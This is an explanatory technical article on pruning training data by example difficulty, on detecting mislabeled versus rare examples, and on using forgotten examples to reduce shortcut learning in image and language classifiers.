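One can see why scarce data favors easy examples by considering a very crude student that just averages y times x over the examples it has. Take T to have length 1. The part of this average that points along T equals the average margin. The rest is noise, with a length of about 1 if there are as many examples as weights. A random subset has an average margin of 0.80, which gives a test error of about 29%. The easiest fifth of a large pool has an average margin of 1.75 and gives about 17%. The hardest fifth has an average margin of only 0.13, so the noise dominates and the error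 is about 46%, hardly better than guessing. (Sorscher and colleagues analyze a better student, one that finds the widest gap, so their error rates differ.)

With plenty of data, the student soon gets close to the teacher, and the two then classify inputs differently only near the boundary. Only hard examples still contain new information, because the student already classifies the easy ones correctly.

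In the paper's main result, the error with random data eventually falls in proportion to 1/(P/N), so a tenfold reduction in error needs ten times as many examples. Always keeping the same fraction of hard examples makes the error fall exponentially at first, but it then returns to the same slow rate. If the fraction kept shrinks as the pool grows, the error can keep falling at least exponentially with the number of examples kept, which means that a fixed number of extra examples cuts the error by at least a constant factor. However, the pool that must be collected and scored grows much faster than the number of examples kept.

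It also requires an accurate scorer. In practice nobody knows T, so the margins have to come from another trained student, whose boundary is tilted by some angle θ. Examples close to the scorer's boundary may be quite far from the teacher's. As a result, there is a minimum fraction below which further pruning no longer helps, even with unlimited data:

| Angle between scorer and teacher | Scorer's test error | Smallest useful fraction to keep |
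|---|---|---|
| 10° | 5.6% | 24% |
| 20° | 11% | 46% |

So a scorer that is right almost 95% of the time already rules out keeping less than about a quarter of the data.

Sorscher and colleagues tested these predictions on real networks, mostly with EL2N as the score. With ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, they found the same switch, as keeping easy images worked better for small datasets and keeping hard ones worked better for large datasets. On a dataset of photographed house numbers, pruning with scores from a network trained for 4 epochs brought back the slow rate, as the theory predicts for a poor scorer, while scores from 40 epochs allowed a lower error. Fine-tuning allowed much heavier pruning. An image network pretrained on a large part of ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs, did at least as well when fine-tuned on a chosen 10% of CIFAR-10 as on all of it.

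The theory fits part of what Freese and Theunissen saw. Extreme pruning leaves few examples, and in that case the easy ones worked better than the hard ones. The simple rule doesn't explain why random subsets worked better still. Sorscher and colleagues calculate that a band of intermediate examples is best between the two extremes, but a random subset contains examples of all levels of difficulty.

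### Results on ImageNet

CIFAR-10 is small, so Sorscher and colleagues also compared ten scores on the standard ImageNet training set, which has about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. They trained ResNet-50, a common image network, on 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% of the images. The table gives top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right category is among the network's five best guesses. Training on all the images gave a top-5 accuracy of 90.8%.

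| Share kept | Random | Forgetting | Memorization | Self-supervised prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 89.8 | 90.4 | 90.2 | 90.2 |
| 80% | 89.9 | 90.1 | 90.7 | 90.5 |
| 70% | 89.1 | 89.5 | 89.8 | 89.5 |
| 60% | 88.2 | 89.1 | 89.0 | 88.5 |

Memorization measures how much more likely a network is to label an image correctly if that image was in the training set. Calculating it takes a lot of computation because it means comparing networks trained with and without each image. The prototype score needs no labels. A network that learned from unlabeled images turns each photograph into a list of numbers, an algorithm groups similar lists into clusters, and the score is the distance from the photograph's list to the center of the nearest cluster. Images close to a center are typical, and pruning removes them first.

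Pruning by forgetting counts beat random removal by 0.2 to 0.9 points. Retraining the same network changes the result by up to about 0.5 points either way, so only the difference at 60% is clearly larger than the noise. With 80% of the images, pruning by memorization or prototype score roughly matched training on the full dataset, while pruning by forgetting was 0.7 points below it. The share that can be removed is much smaller than the 30% for CIFAR-10. Sorscher and colleagues note that ImageNet's creators had already filtered out many uninformative images, which may leave less to prune.

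These results also depend on keeping a minimum number of images in each category. Pruning by any of the scores removed far more images from some categories than from others, which lowered accuracy. The researchers therefore kept at least half as many images in each category as it would have had if all categories had been cut equally. Pruning by forgetting counts alone, without this minimum, should give worse results than those in the table.

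### Imperfect labels and scorers

The 2022 theory assumes correct labels, while *Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat, 2025) lets them come from an imperfect source. It proves that, with abundant data and an excellent scorer, it is best to keep the hard examples if the labels are also excellent, and the easy ones if the labels are poor. This makes sense if the label source is a slightly tilted version of the true rule, because its mistakes then fall mostly near the boundary, where the hard examples are.

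They also asked when a pruned dataset is better than the full one, which is a stricter test than beating a random subset. In their simulations, keeping all the data was best when the dataset was small or the labels were poor. A small set of hard examples gave a lower error than the full data only when data was abundant and the labels were good.

Dohmatob and colleagues found a similar switch on ImageNet. They trained a network on some of the images, used it to label and score the data, and trained a new network on a selection of that data. Keeping easy examples worked better when the first network had 160,000 training images, while keeping hard examples worked better when it had 1.2 million. However, the larger training set also made the first network better at labeling, so the experiment can't separate the effect of more data from the effect of better labels.

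Another assumption is that a good scorer is available even when data is scarce. Cui and Lu (2026) drop this assumption in *Asymptotic Theory of Iterated Empirical Risk Minimization, with Applications to Active Learning*. They study a related problem in which the budget covers only a limited number of labels. Some of those labels are used to train the scorer, which then picks the other examples to label. A scorer trained on too few labels picks badly, but training it on too many leaves little budget for the examples it picks. The error is lowest somewhere in between, and Cui and Lu found the same pattern when they trained classifiers to diagnose pneumonia from chest X-rays.

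In their small-data case, keeping easy examples was consistently worse than keeping hard ones, but the reverse was true when they assumed a perfect scorer. A poor scorer has a misplaced boundary, and the examples it scores as easy are the ones far from that boundary. Training on them can pull the new classifier toward the same mistake. In some other cases, a mix of easy and hard examples worked better than either kind alone.

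In pruning, by contrast, all the examples already have labels, so one can train the scorer on the whole dataset. But when the dataset is small, the scorer still has little training data. The advice to keep easy examples when data is scarce is therefore less reliable than the advice to keep hard ones when data and good labels are plentiful.

### When pruning saves time

Most difficulty scores come from a training run on the full dataset. According to *UNSEEN* (2025), if a share p of the data is removed, scoring and then training on the rest usually takes 2 − p times as long as training once on everything, or 1.7 times as long with 30% removed. Someone who wants a single network would save time by not pruning.

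Pruning can pay off if several networks use the same subset. Let c be the cost of scoring, counted in full training runs, and k the number of networks trained on the subset. Pruning saves time if

c + k(1 − p) < k, or equivalently k > c/p.

For p = 0.3, this gives:

| How one obtains the scores | c | Networks needed to save time |
|---|---|---|
| One full run of the same network | 1 | 4 |
| Ten full runs, averaged | 10 | 34 |
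| One run of ResNet18, to prune for WideResNet | 0.25 | 1 |
| 25 epochs of ResNet18, to prune for WideResNet | 0.03 | 1 |

The last two rows use the training times given earlier, 2 hours for ResNet18 and 8 for WideResNet. A full ResNet18 run followed by WideResNet on 70% of the data takes 7.6 hours, only 24 minutes less than training WideResNet on all the data. Stopping ResNet18 after 25 epochs reduces the total to about 5.9 hours but makes the ranking less exact.

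Pruned datasets are a natural fit for hyperparameter tuning, which can easily take dozens of runs. Sorscher and colleagues imagine "foundation datasets" that someone prunes once and many developers then use to train their own models.

Scores that don't require a full training run can save time even when training only one network. *Selectivity Drives Efficiency* (2026) uses features extracted from images to choose a training subset for networks that recognize places from photographs. Pruning 30% of one dataset reduced the total time, including selection, from 3.545 to 2.757 hours, with almost no change in performance.

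Schmidt and colleagues calculate scores for a small random part of the data and estimate the rest. In the simplest version, an estimated score is a weighted average of the scores of the most similar images in the scored part. They tested this on small versions of the ImageNet photographs and used dynamic uncertainty to remove half of them. Scoring everything and then training took 1,367 minutes, while scoring 10% of the images and estimating the rest took 581 minutes in total. By the 2 − p formula, one ordinary run on all the data would take about 910 minutes.

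But random pruning requires no scores, and it did about as well here as the estimated scores, with 58.56% accuracy compared with 58.51%. The full scores gave 59.08%, an improvement of about half a percentage point that took roughly 900 extra minutes. The estimated scores were more useful on the million generated images, where random pruning did worse. With 95% of the images removed, the estimated scores gave 68.8% accuracy in 114 minutes, compared with 71.4% in 412 minutes for the full scores and 67.4% for random pruning.

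All these calculations assume that training takes the same number of epochs on the subset as on the full data. Sorscher and colleagues removed 20% of ImageNet, then tried adding back about half of the training steps that pruning had saved. Top-5 accuracy rose from 90.2% to about 90.5%, but this difference is within the variation between runs, so the extra steps may not be necessary. If they are, removing 20% of the data shortens training by only about 10%, not counting the time spent computing the scores.

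## Telling rare examples from mislabelled ones

Removing the least-forgotten examples leaves a training set with a larger share of hard ones, and some of those are hard only because their labels are wrong. A forgetting count doesn't distinguish these from the other hard examples. A wrong label can raise the count because training on similar images with the right label moves the model's prediction away from the wrong one. An ambiguous picture can also raise the count, as can a correctly labelled picture of something rare, such as a bus seen from behind, which few other images resemble. Bias-conflicting examples can also be hard to learn.

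### How wrong labels affect forgetting counts

Toneva and colleagues changed the labels of a random 20% of CIFAR-10 and recorded forgetting as before. The most forgotten examples had changed labels, and no example with a changed label was unforgettable. The network also forgot these images much more often than when they had their original labels, so the changed labels caused the extra forgetting.

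Pruning unforgettable examples therefore removes only correctly labelled ones. If 20% of the labels are wrong, pruning 30% of the data this way raises that share to 29%. Even on the original CIFAR-10, the upturn at the end of the removal curve suggests that some of the most forgotten images do harm.

Adding heavy random noise to the pixels of 20% of the images, without changing their labels, produced forgetting counts much like those for changed labels. So a high count can't distinguish an unreadable picture from a clear one with the wrong label.

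Freese and Theunissen randomly changed 30% of the training labels in each of their three datasets, then removed the examples with the lowest forgetting counts or EL2N scores first. Test accuracy collapsed as they removed more, because the mislabeled examples tended to have the highest scores and so stayed in the training set longest. If all the mislabeled examples had stayed, three-quarters of the labels would have been wrong in a dataset cut to 40% of its original size.

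Removing the highest-scoring examples first worked much better, and accuracy rose at first as mislabelled examples were removed. With EL2N on MNIST and CIFAR-10, this did nearly as well as an ideal ranking that removed exactly the examples with changed labels first. So with this many wrong labels, the better pruning order is the reverse of the one that works for clean, plentiful data.

But Freese and Theunissen caution that random label changes may make the results look too good, since real datasets contain a wider range of problems. They also noticed that images that were already hard tended to score lower once mislabeled, presumably because an odd picture contradicts a wrong label less clearly than a typical one does. Reversing the order also discards rare examples along with the mislabeled ones.

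### Why rare examples matter: the long-tail argument

Feldman (2019) argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that rare examples together contribute a lot to accuracy, so losing them matters. He starts by observing that a class such as "bird" is a mixture of many subgroups, such as different species seen from different angles. A few subgroups are common and a great many are rare, a pattern called a "long tail".

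Suppose a model can't classify a subgroup reliably until it has trained on at least one of its members. Many subgroups will have exactly one member in the training set. The model can fit such an example only by memorizing its label, because nothing else in the data indicates what the label should be.

Whether it helps to memorize the only training example of a subgroup depends on how common the subgroup is. If the subgroup makes up about 1/n of all inputs, where n is the size of the training set, getting it right lowers the error rate by about 1/n. If it is far rarer and appeared in the training set by luck, memorizing the example barely lowers the error rate. A single example isn't enough to tell which case applies, so a model that avoids memorizing the useless examples will also miss useful ones. In a long-tailed dataset, the subgroups with a frequency near 1/n together make up a substantial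 share of all inputs.

Feldman turned this into a lower bound on the expected error:

error ≥ best possible error + τ₁ × (expected number of single examples the model gets wrong).

Here, τ₁ is the average frequency of a subgroup, given that it appeared exactly once in the training data. For a numerical example, he takes 50,000 subgroups whose frequencies fall as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and draws 50,000 training examples. About 17% of the examples are then the only one of their subgroup, and τ₁ is about 0.47/50,000. A model that doesn't fit them has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best possible, which is about 15% with ten classes. (Multiplying 17% by 0.47 gives 8 points, but lucky guesses among ten classes presumably recover nearly one of them.)

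The argument also applies to wrong labels. If a mislabeled example belongs to a common subgroup, the other members show what the label should be, so the model doesn't need to memorize the wrong one and may do worse if it does. But if an example is the only member of its subgroup, its recorded label is the best evidence available, so the model should memorize that label even though it might be wrong.

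This is a simplified model, and the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) says it is unclear how well such results carry over to more typical datasets. One recent experiment supports the model. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) trained a network on a version of ImageNet in which some classes have very few images, and added a penalty that stopped memorization. The network failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 training images. For larger classes, the penalty sometimes improved accuracy.

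### Measuring memorization

The memorization score that Sorscher and colleagues used on ImageNet comes from Feldman, who defines it as

P(correct label | example in the training set) − P(correct label | example left out),

where "correct" means matching the recorded label, and the probabilities are over the randomness of training. Here are three invented cases:

| Image | Recorded label | Right when included | Right when left out | Score |
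|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plane in a clear sky | plane | 100% | 99% | 0.01 |
| Bus from behind | bus | 98% | 23% | 0.75 |
| Ordinary truck | frog (wrong) | 95% | 1% | 0.94 |

Feldman suggests treating a label as memorized when its score is above some threshold, such as 0.5. Both the bus and the truck are above it, so this score, like the forgetting count, doesn't separate them.

Calculating the score directly would take millions of training runs, so Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, used a method that needed only thousands. They trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet and 4,000 on CIFAR-100, each on a random 70% of the data. Each example was in the training set of about 70% of the networks and missing from the rest, so they could use the same networks to score every example.

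About 32% of the ImageNet examples had a memorization score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number at random. So the memorized examples contributed more to accuracy than random examples did, even though those with the highest scores included ambiguous and mislabeled pictures as well as atypical ones.

They also estimated how much each training image raised accuracy on each test image. In CIFAR-100, they found 1,015 pairs in which a memorized training image clearly raised accuracy on a test image of the same class. Removing the training images in these pairs lowered overall accuracy from 76.06% to 73.52%. Nearly all of this loss came from the 888 test images in the pairs, where accuracy fell from 72.14% to 45.38%. For 774 of these test images, only one training image had a large effect.

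The long-tail argument predicts this, though duplicates account for part of it. When a training image's effect on a test image was above 0.4, the two were almost always near-duplicates or came from the same series of photographs. More than 80% of the effects were smaller than that, and most of those pairs looked very similar but came from different series.

A training example's effect on other images can help separate useful rare examples from mislabeled ones. The survey *SoK* (2023) points out that an example's effect on itself is not enough to do this. However, measuring the effect on other images requires training thousands of networks, and it misses a rare example's usefulness if the test set has nothing like it. Feldman and Zhang tried to save time by retraining only the last layer of a network that had already been trained on all the data. This was 720 times faster, but it found only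 38 memorized examples in CIFAR-100, compared with 18,099 when they trained whole networks.

### Second-split forgetting

Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, proposed a test with two training stages. They randomly split the training set in half and trained a network on the first half until it gave the recorded label for every example, including the mislabelled ones. Then they continued training it on the second half only, and checked the first-half examples after every epoch. An example's second-split forgetting time is the epoch after which the network no longer gives its recorded label.

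The second half has many correctly labeled trucks, and training on them soon changes the network's answer for the truck labeled "frog" to "truck". The bus seen from behind has few or no counterparts there, so training doesn't push the network's answer toward any particular new label, and the network loses the original one slowly. Maini and colleagues also consider "complex" examples, which are hard to learn but not rare. The network tends to keep these, because the second half has others like them.

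The paper proves a version of this for a simplified linear model. At some point during the second stage, the model no longer predicts the wrong label but still classifies the rare example correctly. If training continues forever, the model forgets the rare example too, so the useful signal is how early it forgets an example.

To test the method, they changed 10% of the labels in several image datasets. The table shows the AUC, which is the chance that a random mislabeled example gets a more suspicious score than a random correctly labeled one. A score that carries no information has an AUC of 0.5.

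| Dataset | Forgetting count | Learning time | Confidence during training | Second-split forgetting time | Learning and second-split times combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.377 | 0.973 | 0.965 | 0.997 | 0.998 |
| Imagenette | 0.781 | 0.834 | 0.786 | 0.931 | 0.957 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.580 | 0.740 | 0.947 | 0.938 | 0.958 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.300 | 0.700 | 0.860 | 0.865 | 0.926 |

(Learning time is the epoch from which the network always gets the example right. Imagenette is a small set of ImageNet photographs in ten classes.)

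Unlike Toneva and colleagues, Maini and colleagues found that mislabeled examples usually had *fewer* forgetting events than correctly labeled ones, on both MNIST and CIFAR-100. They suggest that the network often learns wrong labels very late, which leaves little time to forget them. They also stopped training soon after the network had fitted everything, while Toneva and colleagues trained for 200 epochs and ranked never-learned examples as the most forgotten. A low count in a short run is therefore weak evidence that a label is right. *LiLAW* (2025) reports an extreme case, CIFAR-100 with 50% label noise. At epochs 3 and 10, forgetting counts had AUCs of 0.50 and 0.58 for detecting mislabeled examples, compared with 0.97 and 0.96 for the average margin between the network's output for the recorded label and its highest output for any other label.

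Second-split forgetting isn't clearly the best detector of mislabelled examples. On CIFAR-10, summing the network's confidence in the recorded label over ordinary training did slightly better. The stronger argument for second-split forgetting is that its mistakes do less harm to accuracy. When the data had wrong labels, removing the most quickly forgotten examples improved test accuracy, while removing the latest-learned ones did little better than random removal. When the labels were clean, removing the most quickly forgotten examples still reduced accuracy less than removing random ones.

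Maini and colleagues also tested rarity separately by merging the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 into 20 broader ones, each made up of five subgroups that ranged in size from 500 images down to about 32. The smaller the subgroup, the later the network learned its images, but subgroup size had little to do with how soon the network forgot them in the second stage. Late learning therefore suggests that an example is rare, complex or mislabeled, and quick forgetting in the second stage then points to a wrong label.

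The method also works on text. The paper lists ten sentences from film reviews that BERT had forgotten by the third epoch, and all ten had wrong labels. One was "Lacks depth", labeled as positive.

It has several weaknesses:

- **Wrong labels in rare subgroups.** In an experiment on artificial data reported in the appendix of *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, the network forgot such examples about as slowly as correctly labeled rare ones. The second half had too few similar examples to contradict the wrong label. This is the case in which, according to Feldman, the data can't show what the label should be.
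- **The learning rate.** If it is very low, the network forgets almost nothing from the first half, and nearly all examples look the same. If it is very high, the network may forget everything.
- **Ambiguous and bias-conflicting images.** On CIFAR-10, the network also quickly forgot some correctly labeled images. In a test with only horses and planes, these included horses against blue sky and planes against green backgrounds.

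### How many good examples a noise filter removes

A filter with an AUC near 1 can still raise many false alarms if few labels are wrong. In *Unmasking Removal-Budget Confounding*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) give error rates for a filter that combines three signals: how difficult an image is during training, how many of its nearest neighbors have a different label, and how far it is from the center of its cluster. They corrupted 5% of CIFAR-10, mostly by changing labels but also by replacing some images with visual outliers.

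The simplest version of the filter had an AUC of 0.98 and caught 98.4% of the corrupted examples, but it also removed 10.3% of the clean ones. In a training set of 50,000 with 5% corruption, that means removing about 2,460 corrupted examples and 4,890 clean ones, so only about a third of the removed examples were corrupted. With 20% corruption, the share rose to 77%, mainly because there were more corrupted examples to find.

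Many of the false alarms were hard but correct examples. Chen and colleagues counted a clean image as hard if it was among the most difficult 20% of its class. Such images made up 53.3% of false alarms at 5% corruption and 73.8% at 10%, but only 12.0% at 20%. The share was probably low at 20% corruption because the corrupted examples themselves filled most of the hardest 20%, leaving few clean images that could count as hard. The share also depended heavily on the cutoff. At 5% corruption, it was 18.2% when "hard" meant the top 10% and 81.3% when it meant the top 30%.

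They also found that some apparent improvements came from removing fewer examples. A version of the filter with four groups instead of three had far fewer false alarms, but the advantage disappeared when both versions removed the same number of images. To show that a filter spares rare examples, researchers should therefore compare it with filters that remove the same number of examples or catch the same share of wrong labels.

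*Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025) makes comparisons of this kind. It lets each method flag the same share of the data as is mislabelled, such as 5% when 5% of the labels are wrong, and measures the share of wrong labels the method misses. No method was best in every case. The most reliable one averaged the network's predicted probabilities over all epochs, then compared the average for the recorded label with the highest average among the other labels. But the paper assumes that a specialist correctly relabels everything the method flags, so a falsely flagged rare example takes some of the specialist's time but stays in the dataset. For rare examples, this assumption matters more than the choice of method.

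### A sorting procedure

These results suggest the following steps, although none of the papers tests them together:

1. Train several networks in the ordinary way. For each example, record the averaged probabilities that Pickler and colleagues recommend and the epoch from which the network always gets it right. Average over the runs, because Daga and Ramu found that single fine-tuning runs agree only moderately on how quickly the network forgets each example.
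2. Change a few hundred labels on purpose and run second-split forgetting. If the network doesn't quickly forget the changed labels, adjust the learning rate and try again.
3. Restore the changed labels and repeat the second-split test with the halves swapped, so that every example gets a score.
4. Sort the examples using the table below, which follows the pattern Maini and colleagues saw on MNIST.
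5. For each suspected wrong label, look up the most similar images according to the network's internal features, and check their labels.

| Learned in the first stage | In the second stage | Probably | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | kept | typical | may be pruned |
| Late | kept, or lost slowly | rare or complex | keep |
| Late | lost quickly | mislabeled | check the neighbors |
| Early | lost quickly | ambiguous or bias-conflicting | have a person look |

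Timing affects step 1 as well. *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking* (2025) proposes a way to recover hard but correctly labeled examples from noisy data. According to the paper, the network has not yet learned the correct labels if filtering happens too early, and has already fitted the wrong ones if it happens too late.

If a suspicious example has many close neighbors and nearly all of them share a different label, it is fairly safe to drop or relabel it automatically. If it has few close neighbors, a person has to check it, because retraining on the same data can't show whether the label is right. A person should also check any example on which the scores disagree, and any suspicious example from a category where mistakes have serious consequences.

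Checking all of the roughly 7,350 images that Chen and colleagues' filter flagged would take about 20 hours at ten seconds each. Someone who doesn't have time for that could drop only the examples with the top few percent of scores, though this is a cruder way to protect small subsets. Retinal scans would take longer to check, and the reviewer would need to be able to recognize a rare disease.

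## Finding shortcuts through forgotten examples and fine-tuning on them again

Some correctly labeled examples are hard for a model because they contradict a shortcut it has learned. If a model tends to forget such examples, tracking what it forgets could help find them even when nobody has recorded the spurious feature behind the shortcut. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues tested this idea on three text datasets. They trained language models on all the data, then for a second round on the forgotten examples, hoping to weaken the shortcuts.

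### MNLI and HANS

The main dataset was MNLI, which has 392,703 pairs of sentences for training. The task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). Two spurious features make the task easier than it should be. The label is more often entailment when the sentences share many words, and more often contradiction when the second sentence has a negation word such as "not" or "never", presumably because negating a sentence is an easy way to contradict it.

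HANS is a set of 30,000 test pairs on which the word-overlap shortcut fails. For example, "The president advised the doctor" doesn't imply "The doctor advised the president", although both sentences have the same words. HANS targets three versions of the shortcut, which *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025) lists as the lexical overlap, subsequence and constituent heuristics. A model using these heuristics assumes that a sentence implies, respectively, anything built from its words, any unbroken run of its words, or any complete phrase inside it. HANS has only two labels, so "neutral" and "contradiction" both count as non-entailment. A model that always answers "entailment" gets about half the pairs right.

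### What the forgotten examples have in common

Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues recorded forgetting for BERT and for two weak models trained for five epochs each. One weak model was a bag-of-words classifier, which ignores word order and so can't tell the two sentences about the doctor apart. The other was a BiLSTM, which reads the words in order. As before, their forgettable examples include those a model never learned.

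The table compares these examples with the whole training set. Word overlap is the number of words the two sentences share, divided by the number of distinct words in the pair.

| MNLI examples | Contradictions with a negation word | Other pairs with a negation word | Word overlap, entailment | Word overlap, other labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 31.5% | 10.4% | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Forgotten by bag-of-words | 9.9% | 11.5% | 0.26 | 0.30 |
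| Forgotten by BiLSTM | 11.5% | 11.2% | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Forgotten by BERT | 14.2% | 12.3% | 0.26 | 0.26 |

Contradictions are three times as likely as other pairs to have a negation word in the full dataset, but slightly less likely among the examples the bag-of-words model forgot. The link between word overlap and entailment also reverses among the forgotten examples. The negation pattern changes similarly in FEVER, a dataset of factual claims to check against evidence, where 16.4% of refuted claims have a negation word, compared with 1.2% of other claims. Among the forgotten examples, the shares are 1.6% and 3.1%.

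These percentages mean that the bag-of-words model was about four times as likely to forget a contradiction without a negation word as one with a negation word. For the other two labels, a negation word made forgetting only about 12% more likely. So the forgotten set differs mainly because it leaves out examples that fit the shortcut. It has few extra examples of the most useful kind, which contain a negation word but are not labeled contradiction.

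### Why weak models find better examples

The bag-of-words model had 63,390 forgettable examples, or 16% of the training set, while BERT had only 17,748, or 4.5%. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues suggest using the bag-of-words model's list because it contains more varied examples and because a small model memorizes less, so it is more likely to keep failing on examples that contradict its shortcuts. BERT can memorize many of those early in training, and the examples it still gets wrong may include a larger share of ambiguous or mislabeled pairs.

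The bag-of-words list's advantage doesn't come only from its length. A second round of fine-tuning on just 17,748 randomly chosen examples from it still worked significantly better than a second round on BERT's own list.

The weak model also takes less computation. Five epochs of the bag-of-words model took 20 to 30 minutes on four graphics processors, about as long as a single epoch of BERT on MNLI.

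### The second round of fine-tuning

The recipe has three steps:

1. Train the weak model for five epochs, check every example after each epoch, and collect the forgettable ones.
2. Fine-tune BERT on the full training set for three epochs, with a learning rate of 0.00005.
3. Continue with the same BERT model for three more epochs on the forgettable examples only, with a learning rate of 0.00001.

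The lower learning rate presumably limits how much of the first round BERT loses in the second. These are the accuracies for different second rounds:

| Examples in the second round | Number | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 84.4% | 62.9% |
| Random | 63,390 | 84.3% | 63.6% |
| Forgotten by BERT | 17,748 | 83.0% | 68.9% |
| Forgotten by BiLSTM | 46,740 | 82.9% | 70.4% |
| Forgotten by bag-of-words | 63,390 | 83.1% | 70.5% |

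The random set, a control, gave BERT as much extra training as the bag-of-words set but raised accuracy on HANS by only 0.7 points, compared with 7.6. The larger improvement therefore comes from the choice of examples. But training on the bag-of-words set lowered accuracy on MNLI by 1.3 points.

They repeated this on QQP, a dataset of question pairs labelled by whether both questions mean the same thing. In place of HANS, they tested on PAWS, whose question pairs share many words but often differ in meaning. Accuracy on PAWS rose from 34.5% to 48.8%, while accuracy on QQP fell from 90.9% to 89.0%. The gain on PAWS is large, but BERT still got more than half of the pairs wrong. Accuracy on PAWS also varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 5.2 points, and the test has only 677 pairs.

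On FEVER, fine-tuning again on the forgotten examples raised accuracy on the ordinary test from 86.1% to 87.1%. It also raised accuracy on two versions of a test that penalizes models for ignoring the evidence, from 57.7% to 61.0% and from 64.7% to 67.0%.

Larger models started out more robust and still improved with a second round of fine-tuning on forgotten examples. The large version of XLNet, another pretrained language model, went from 76.1% to 83.1% on HANS. The large version of BERT reached 70.6% without a second round, about the same as the smaller BERT with one. A larger model is therefore an alternative to the second round for someone who can afford it.

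### Did BERT unlearn the shortcut?

A model can improve on HANS just by answering "entailment" less often. Before the second round of fine-tuning, BERT already gave the entailment pairs in HANS higher probabilities of entailment than the other pairs. But its probabilities were so high overall that separating the two groups would have required a cutoff far above the usual 50%. After the second round, the best cutoff was about 50%.

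Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues also report MNLI accuracy separately for pairs with high and low word overlap:

| Pairs | Before | After | Relation to the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment, high overlap | 89.9% | 85.1% | bias-aligned |
| Entailment, low overlap | 76.0% | 73.4% | bias-conflicting |
| Not entailment, high overlap | 85.5% | 86.9% | bias-conflicting |
| Not entailment, low overlap | 84.6% | 85.0% | bias-aligned |

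They take these results to mean that BERT improved on the minority examples. It did improve on pairs with high overlap and no entailment, the kind HANS tests. But its accuracy fell by 2.6 points on entailment pairs with low overlap, which also contradict the shortcut and were already the hardest group. If BERT had only stopped relying on word overlap, it should have improved on both kinds of pair. The results fit better with BERT relying somewhat less on overlap and also becoming less likely to answer "entailment" overall.

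The recipe also brought no improvement on the Stress tests, adversarial NLI (pairs that people wrote to fool models) or MNLI-hard (the part of MNLI that a model can't solve by reading only the second sentence). The researchers suspected that the weak models hadn't learned the shortcuts that matter there. For MNLI-hard, they trained a BiLSTM on the second sentence alone and used its forgettable examples for the second round. Accuracy rose from 76.5% to 78.0%. This supports their explanation, but they had to know the shortcut before they could build the right weak model. Without such knowledge, the method works only for shortcuts that a general-purpose weak model happens to learn.

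### Training only on the forgotten examples

If forgotten examples are so useful, one might try skipping the first round. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on the forgettable examples alone and compared the result with random sets of the same size:

| Model that forgot the examples | Number | MNLI, forgotten | MNLI, random | HANS, forgotten | HANS, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 17,748 | 49.6% | 74.7% | 37.9% | 50.8% |
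| BiLSTM | 46,740 | 66.7% | 78.8% | 54.0% | 51.3% |
| Bag-of-words | 63,390 | 68.2% | 79.9% | 55.4% | 51.8% |

(The paper's text gives 37.9% as the MNLI accuracy for the first set, but according to its table that is the HANS accuracy.)

When BERT trained only on its own forgettable examples, its accuracy on MNLI was 25 points lower than when it trained on random examples. Its accuracy on HANS was below 50%, which is worse than guessing. Training on the same 17,748 examples after the full dataset had raised HANS accuracy by 6 points, so whether they help or harm depends on what the model has already learned.

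The paper contrasts this with the image results of Toneva and colleagues, who kept about 70% of CIFAR-10. BERT's forgettable examples make up only 4.5% of MNLI. When Freese and Theunissen pruned image data that heavily, random subsets also worked better than the hardest examples, so the contrast may have little to do with language.

Wrong and disputed labels probably make it worse. When BERT still can't fit an example after several epochs, it is often because people would disagree about the answer. Ordinary examples outweigh these in a full dataset, but in a set of only 17,748 they may be a large part of what BERT learns from. The weak models' lists should be less affected, because they also contain many ordinary pairs that are too difficult for a weak model. This fits their smaller gap of about 12 points.

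### Just Train Twice

The best-known method of this type doesn't use forgetting. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, collect the training examples that a first model misclassifies at a single point in training. They call this the error set, E. They then train a new model on all the data, with more weight on E:

total loss = λ × (sum of losses on E) + (sum of losses on all other examples).

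In practice, each epoch includes λ copies of each example in E and one copy of every other example. Training of the first model must stop early, or the model will fit the whole training set and E will be empty, as it would be for the Waterbirds network that classified every training image correctly.

Because the second model trains on everything, it always has ordinary examples to learn from. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues get a similar effect by fine-tuning the model from the first round. Their forgettable set also includes examples that the weak model learned, forgot and later relearned, which a single check at the end of training would miss.

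The table shows accuracy on four datasets. Group DRO, which Sagawa and colleagues introduced along with Waterbirds, concentrates training on whichever group has the highest loss. It needs a group label for every training example, so it is a rough upper limit.

| Dataset | Ordinary training, average | Ordinary training, worst group | Just Train Twice, average | Just Train Twice, worst group | Group DRO, worst group |
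|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3% | 72.6% | 93.3% | 86.7% | 91.4% |
| CelebA (blond hair) | 95.6% | 47.2% | 88.0% | 81.1% | 88.9% |
| MNLI | 82.4% | 67.9% | 78.6% | 72.6% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 92.6% | 57.4% | 91.1% | 69.3% | 69.9% |

(CivilComments contains online comments. The task is to recognize toxic ones, and the spurious feature is the mention of groups such as Muslims or women.)

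On average, Just Train Twice closed about 75% of the gap between ordinary training and Group DRO. It did worst on MNLI, where it closed about half.

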